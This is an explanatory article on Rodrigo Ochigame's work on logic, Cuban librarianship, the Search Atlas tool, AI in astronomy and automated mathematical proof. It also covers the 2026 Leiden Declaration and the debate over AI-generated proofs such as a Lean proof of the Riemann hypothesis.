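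A better reply is that the two machines can do the same things, but many disputes about computing are about what people choose to make a computer do. A hospital can program the same binary computer to halt when records conflict, to trust the newest record, or to keep both and warn the doctor. Someone who knows da Costa's logic is more likely to think of the third option. This reply defends unorthodox models as a source of ideas for designers, which is a more modest claim than Ochigame's about the cultural assumptions inside logic.

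### Libraries that go looking for readers

The Cuban case fits this more modest claim well because it concerns what a library chooses to show people. Ochigame described it in "Informatics of the Oppressed", a title that echoes *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* by the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire. The case centers on María Teresa Freyre de Andrade, a librarian who had gone to prison and into exile under earlier governments. In 1959, after the revolution, Fidel Castro appointed her director of the National Library in Havana.

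Freyre de Andrade thought that in a conventional public library "the book stands still on its shelf" until a reader comes for it. She wanted a "popular library" that would go out and find readers. Her staff sent buses as mobile libraries to rural areas that had no library. Cuban librarians also sought out works that libraries had excluded before the revolution, including politically critical publications from the 1950s. They made neglected views visible both by changing what the collection contained and by taking it to people who would not have asked for it.

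When Cuba built its own computing industry, its information scientists inherited these aims. In the interview *Big tech companies hold consumers and governments hostage with dependency-based discourse* (2025), Ochigame said that the Cubans recognized that the metrics and algorithms they used to rank information "could never be neutral". Suppose a library has ten reports on a land dispute, nine by landowners' associations and one by the people living on the land, and its search screen shows five. If the program ranks reports by how many people have read them, the landowners' reports may well take all five places. If it first takes the most-read report from each side, the residents' report comes first or second. Both rules are exact and any computer can run them, but somebody has to decide whether the sides of a dispute matter and what those sides are.

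In Cuba, the state had great power over such decisions. In *Bibliotecas y revolución en Cuba*, Salvatore argues that the revolution did not keep its promise to spread books and libraries through the countryside, and calls the library system centralized and strongly statist. In June 1961, Castro told a gathering of intellectuals in the National Library that they could have everything within the revolution and nothing against it. A government can rescue books its predecessor suppressed and still suppress those of its own critics. The Cuban example is therefore good evidence that librarians can design a system around visibility, but not that the system made all marginalized people visible.

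Soviet *informatika* and Anglo-American information science both influenced the field in Cuba, according to *Historical-Epistemological Reflections of Information Science, and the Singularity of Its Construction*. Ochigame finds the Cuban work distinctive for the purpose to which Cubans put these methods.

Ochigame first heard of Freyre de Andrade at MIT in 2019, from a retired librarian named Theresa Tobin. In the 2025 interview, Ochigame said that Google Scholar indexes none of Freyre de Andrade's main books. The reason may be that older works in Spanish have no digital copies, but researchers who rely on Google Scholar will still miss them. Ochigame thinks that popular histories of search engines make a similar omission when they credit a few inventors. In a passage quoted in the University of Warwick's *The responsibilities of decontextualisers* (2026), they wrote that such histories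 leave out the information scientists on whose work Google depended, and the librarians "whose feminized labor is never valued as creative".

The article appeared in Portuguese as a book, *Informática do oprimido*, in 2025, which the interview describes as a translation. Ochigame used the occasion to make proposals for Brazil, where some mobile plans let customers use WhatsApp without paying for data. Ochigame called this a very unfair advantage for Meta, which owns WhatsApp. They would ban such offers for big technology companies and subsidize access to services such as Signal, a nonprofit messaging app, for people who have run out of phone credit. They also want public email and cloud computing, modeled on the supercomputers that Brazilian laboratories already share with university researchers. Ochigame called the cost "rather modest" but gave no figure.

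Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) also bring Freire's ideas into computer science, using them in *Information Access of the Oppressed* to imagine search and information platforms that would help people free themselves from oppression.

### Search Atlas

Ochigame told MIT News that the Cuban principle of giving visibility to marginalized views guides their own search engines. They built the best-known of these, Search Atlas, with Katherine Ye, then a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Ochigame and Ye presented it in a paper, *Search Atlas* (2021), at an Association for Computing Machinery conference on the design of interactive systems.

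Google adjusts its results to a user's location and language, so people in different countries rarely see each other's results. Search Atlas sends one query to Google under several location and language settings. It collects the results through a third-party scraper, a service that copies web pages automatically, according to Vice's *This Tool Shows How Google Changes Its Search Results Around the World*. It then shows the user three sets of results side by side, according to ArnoldIT's *Search Atlas Demonstrates Google Search Bias by Location* (2021).

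One query was an image search for "Tiananmen Square". With the location set to Britain or Singapore, Google returned pictures of the Chinese government's crackdown on the 1989 student protests. With settings that imitated a search from China, it returned sunny pictures of the square with tourists. A search about the war in Ethiopia, with the location set to Ethiopia, brought up pages that criticized Western diplomatic pressure and suggested that the United States and others wanted to weaken the country. With the location set to Kenya or the United States, the search gave more prominence to explanatory reports from outlets such as the BBC and The New York Times, according to Gizmodo's *Search Atlas Shows How Google Results Differ*.

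These comparisons show that the settings can change what a user learns about a political event, but not why. Possible causes include government pressure, the language of the available pages, and what local users tend to click on. Google told Wired in 2021 that censorship did not explain the Tiananmen results. It said its software shows tourist pictures when it detects an interest in travel, which is more likely for people near Beijing or searching in Chinese. This explanation is plausible, and it also supports Ochigame's view, because software that responds to a presumed interest in travel still puts the massacre further down the page. The comparison is weak evidence of what people in Beijing see, since the Chinese government blocks Google. A few striking queries also can't show how often results differ this much.

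Ochigame concluded that "any attempt to quantify relevance necessarily encodes moral and political priorities." That is persuasive for searches about wars and massacres, where the order of the results favours one account over another. It matters much less for someone looking up a pharmacy's opening hours, because almost any sensible ranking would put the same page first.

Search Atlas is also less radical than the logic from Curitiba or the machine from Kolkata. It runs on ordinary computers and relies on Google's rankings, which it displays for comparison. A user can discover that Ethiopians and Americans get different news, but a source that Google ranks low in every country also ranks low in Search Atlas.

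## How does Ochigame study AI in science and mathematics?

Ochigame interviews scientists who use AI, takes part in their discussions and sometimes builds computational models to see what other choices would have produced. In 2024 the Dutch Research Council gave Ochigame a Veni grant, worth up to 320,000 euros, for a project called "Beyond 'Ground Truth': An Anthropology of AI at the Limits of Scientific Knowledge". Ground truth is data that researchers treat as correct and use to train or check a machine-learning model, such as photographs that people have labelled for a program that recognizes cats. Ochigame studies fields where researchers have little or no such data and must decide what else to accept as evidence.

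The project covers deduction in pure mathematics, observation in particle physics and cosmology, and prediction in climate science, according to Leiden University's *Veni grant for research on how AI is transforming science*. Climate scientists who model Amazonia have to consider extreme scenarios that have never happened. They can test whether a model reproduces the past, but accuracy in ordinary years is weak evidence that it can predict the effects of a drought worse than any on record.

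### The sharpened black hole

In 2019 astronomers published the first image of a black hole, using data from eight observatories around the world. The data were noisy and had large gaps, so the astronomers' algorithms had to make assumptions to produce a picture. In 2023 Lia Medeiros and colleagues released a sharper image, made from the same data with a machine-learning method called PRIMO. Because there were no trusted pictures of black holes to train it on, the team trained it on images from simulations and then applied it to the real observations.

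Suppose, to simplify, that telescopes can measure only the combined brightness of two neighbouring patches of sky, and the total is 10. The patches could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. If one patch is nine times as bright as the other in nearly all the simulations, the trained model will output 9 and 1. That answer agrees with the measurement, but so does 5 and 5, so the agreement doesn't confirm the simulations.

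Ochigame doesn't oppose this kind of research but wants people to interpret the results cautiously, according to Leiden University's *Scientists should be careful when interpreting results of AI models*. Ochigame used other algorithms and models to make alternative images from the same data, and Rijksmuseum Boerhaave in Leiden exhibited some of them. Ochigame took the same approach with Search Atlas, changing one choice and comparing the results. The images show how much the picture depends on the astronomers' choices, but not which picture is best, since a bad algorithm also produces a different image. Simulations based on well-tested physics are a better guide than arbitrary guesses.

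Mathematics fits the project's title less well. A program can check every step of a suitably written proof, which gives mathematicians more certainty than astronomers or climate scientists get. But they disagree about whether a proof that nobody understands is good enough, and Ochigame has published most on this question.

### What counts as a proof

Ochigame came to the subject by accident. In 2022 the organizers of the Fields Medal Symposium in Toronto asked them to respond to an essay on automation by Akshay Venkatesh, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. Ochigame expected to give one talk and return to other projects. But Ochigame recalled in the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Rodrigo Ochigame* that they then met people who had spent their lives in mathematics and sat around the coffee table asking, "What is it that we do?"

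Ochigame's *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (2023) starts from two ideals of proof that the philosopher Ian Hacking named after Descartes and Leibniz. A Cartesian proof is one that a reader can, after some study, grasp as a whole. A Leibnizian proof sets out every step so that someone can check it mechanically, line by line. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². A Cartesian proof shows this with a square of dots, where each new odd number adds an L-shaped border that makes the square one dot wider. A Leibnizian proof checks that 1 = 1², then that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)².

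Most research falls short of both ideals. Nobody can hold a very long proof in mind at once, so readers grasp its general strategy and then work through it one part at a time, or trust specialists for the parts they can't follow. Hardly anyone writes out every step from the axioms either. Ochigame concluded that mathematicians define a valid proof in Leibnizian terms but in practice judge proofs mostly by understanding and trust, through seminars and peer review.

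How much a computer disturbs this arrangement depends on what it does:

| Form of automation | What the computer does | Example | What people still have to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Does arithmetic faster | Multiplying large numbers | Everything, as before |
| Case analysis | Searches a large number of cases | The 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which involved fewer than 2,000 cases | The strategy and the program, but not each case |
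| Deduction | Checks a chain of reasoning or searches for one | The 2022 check of a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, which took more than twenty people | At least what the code says the theorem is |

Case analysis proves a theorem only if it covers every case. For example, one standard estimate of the number of primes below x is too high over an enormous range, and the earliest known exception is near 10³¹⁶. Checking trillions of cases would have wrongly suggested that the estimate is always too high.

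Ochigame calls a proof written as code a computer-encoded proof, and objects to the idea that such proofs remove the need for human judgment. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The program will accept a very short proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, but the original claim will remain unproved. A person has to notice the bad definition, which is easy in this example. But in 2020 Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot needed thousands of lines of code just to define perfectoid spaces, which Scholze had introduced, and then had to make sure that the code described what he had in mind.

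Mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever finishes the proof first. In the essay, Ochigame also doubted that this custom could be fair to people who write programs, clean data or explain a computer's proof to others. As a warning, they cited a 1988 decision by the planners of a detector at Stanford's particle accelerator to name physicists as authors on all physics papers and leave engineers off most of them. Ochigame also feared that computing power would give rich institutions an advantage and make researchers more dependent on corporate and military sponsors. The US National Security Agency had funded early work on using proofs to check programs, and in 2023 Microsoft was the main developer of Lean, a widely used language for computer-encoded proofs. Ochigame proposed giving less credit for finishing first and more for the gradual, collective work behind a result.

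### How the 2023 prediction fared

In 2023 Ochigame knew of no important theorem that a computer had first proved with little human guidance. They thought one might appear, perhaps with a proof so obscure that nobody could understand even its general structure. In that case, they predicted, mathematicians would debate intensely whether to accept trust in the programs that constructed and checked the proof as a new standard. Ochigame calls such a proof "deeply automated".

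Two results of 2026 each met part of this description. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old guess about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians then explained the model's solution well, so it was not obscure. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeta function that has deep consequences for the distribution of primes. He had made the proof with the company's model Claude, and its roughly 17 million lines of Lean were probably more than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge published no readable version. He first said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he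 had been joking and the true figure was 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

This proof was obscure enough, but Alpöge had guided Claude for months. OpenAI's October release of 377 results is a better example of little guidance, because most of them came from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's account in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. In an interview that the Lorentz Center published in February 2026, Ochigame had called it simplistic to imagine letting AI loose to discover mathematics on its own, a judgment that looked wrong within the year.

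The intense debate came, but it was mostly about something else. The organizations behind Lean and its main library certified the Riemann proof the day after its release and declared "full confidence" in it. This was quick partly because mathematicians needed less trust than Ochigame's proposed standard requires. They had to trust the several programs they ran to check the proof, but not Claude, which constructed it. They also had to confirm that the code stated the real Riemann hypothesis. This is the human check Ochigame had insisted on, and it was among four questions Buzzard had posted eight days before the release.

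People argue instead about what such a proof is worth. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, ask what mathematicians had gained when the proof was certified. Mathematicians had good grounds for accepting the theorem, but could not yet explain why the argument works or where its ideas might lead. Ochigame anticipated this point too, writing in 2023 that for many mathematicians, understanding is "the very point of doing mathematics". Ochigame was therefore right about the conflict between certainty and understanding, but wrong to expect that mathematicians would hesitate over certainty.

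### The Leiden Declaration

Ochigame has also tried to influence how mathematicians respond to AI. The idea for a joint statement came up when Ochigame was talking with the mathematicians Ursula Martin of Oxford and Michael Harris of Columbia in a pub during a conference in Cambridge, according to Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*. They decided to take it to a workshop in Leiden that Ochigame was organizing with Venkatesh, Commelin, Lenny Taelman and Mateja Jamnik. The workshop ran from 15 to 19 September 2025, according to the Lorentz Center's *Mechanization and Mathematical Research*, and brought together about sixty people, including historians and philosophers.

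Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology then led a drafting group of 16 authors, including Ochigame, Martin and Harris. Their attitudes to AI were "extremely varied", according to siliconreckoner (2026), Harris's newsletter. Ochigame called the writing a "long, arduous process" and doubted that they had ever seen so much debate over so short a text, according to Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. The group published the 11-page *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It describes five threats:

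- AI produces convincing proofs with errors that are hard to find, and reviewers can't keep up.
- Models use published work without citing it, and some companies obtained that work by violating copyright.
- Mathematicians may come to depend on expensive commercial AI, which disadvantages those who lack access or refuse to use it.
- Companies announce results in press releases before other mathematicians can evaluate them, and exaggerate what their systems did.
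- Researchers may choose questions because they suit AI or its owners, and lose control of their own field.

The authors want mathematicians to disclose the tools and methods they use, keep credit and responsibility with people, and continue publishing in peer-reviewed venues. They want universities and societies to provide legal help to researchers negotiating with companies, and governments to regulate the industry and pay for public alternatives. They don't ask for a ban. Ochigame applied these concerns to the unit distance result, saying it raised "deep worries about closed access", poor attribution and secrecy about methods and resources, as quoted in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

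Much of this resembles Ochigame's essay, including the term "computer-encoded". But the essay proposed shifting credit towards collective work, while the declaration defends the principle that specific authors take credit for specific results. Because the declaration has 16 authors, it is impossible to tell whether Ochigame changed their mind or compromised.

The journal *Nature* endorsed the declaration in an editorial, while some critics thought it did not go far enough, according to Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* (2026). On 13 November 2026, the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page listed 4,443 names. Anyone can sign, and the list includes students and people in industry, so the number doesn't measure opinion among research mathematicians.

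### The critics and the case for AI

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, attended the workshop but did not sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he agreed with most of the recommendations but doubted some of the principles. The declaration says that companies should not train models on mathematicians' work without consent. Gowers replied that nearly all papers now appear free online before any journal publishes them, and that authors are delighted when human readers learn from their work. He was also less worried about errors than a year earlier, having just used an AI system to translate a complicated paper into Lean without knowing the language. The Riemann proof supports his view of errors when a result comes with code, but not for the ordinary AI-written papers that journal editors have to assess.

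Gowers's main disagreement concerns credit. If one person got an AI to solve a famous problem with a single prompt, and another worked out what the solution meant and taught it to everyone else, Gowers would give most of the credit to the second person. This view is close to Ochigame's position in 2023, and closer than the declaration is. Gowers can even imagine theorems without owners, much as most stars have no names. But he fears that people will stop spending years learning mathematics, leaving a vast literature that nobody knows how to use.

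The mathematician David Bachman, writing as profbachman in *The Leiden Declaration*, objected that the declaration protects the customs of mathematics more than its values. The declaration asks colleagues to consider whether those values may be worth a delay in results. Bachman asked what should happen if the choice were between a proof nobody can read and no proof at all. His example, in June, was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis 10 billion lines long. The real one was far shorter, but within five months it raised his question, which the declaration does not answer.

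Others see more to gain. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) adopt Terence Tao's argument that journals, prizes and careers developed when proofs were scarce. With proofs now abundant, mathematicians could spend their time explaining results, exploring the mathematics around them and working together on a much larger scale. Hadari and Koberda go further, proposing to build communities of AI systems that develop mathematics from different starting points, to learn which human concepts are inevitable and which are accidents of history. Their plan would experimentally test something close to Ochigame's claim that formal models are products of particular cultures.

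Tao himself has become more worried. On 11 September 2026, a few months after he appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published a separate declaration. Tao (2026) opened it to other signatories, as the Leiden group had done with theirs. Earlier that week, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the medalists described a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics, and warned that mass-produced proofs endanger the field's human culture.

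Not everyone follows the Leiden declaration's rule that credit belongs only to people. According to Hadari and Koberda, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has credited a person with solving the unit distance problem, and Gowers thinks nobody should, since OpenAI's model came up with the proof. The declaration also asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, but readers can learn very little from a disclosure. In September 2026, a journal asked either Hadari or Koberda for an opinion on a paper whose author acknowledged help from AI, and he could not tell from the acknowledgment whether AI had written the whole paper.
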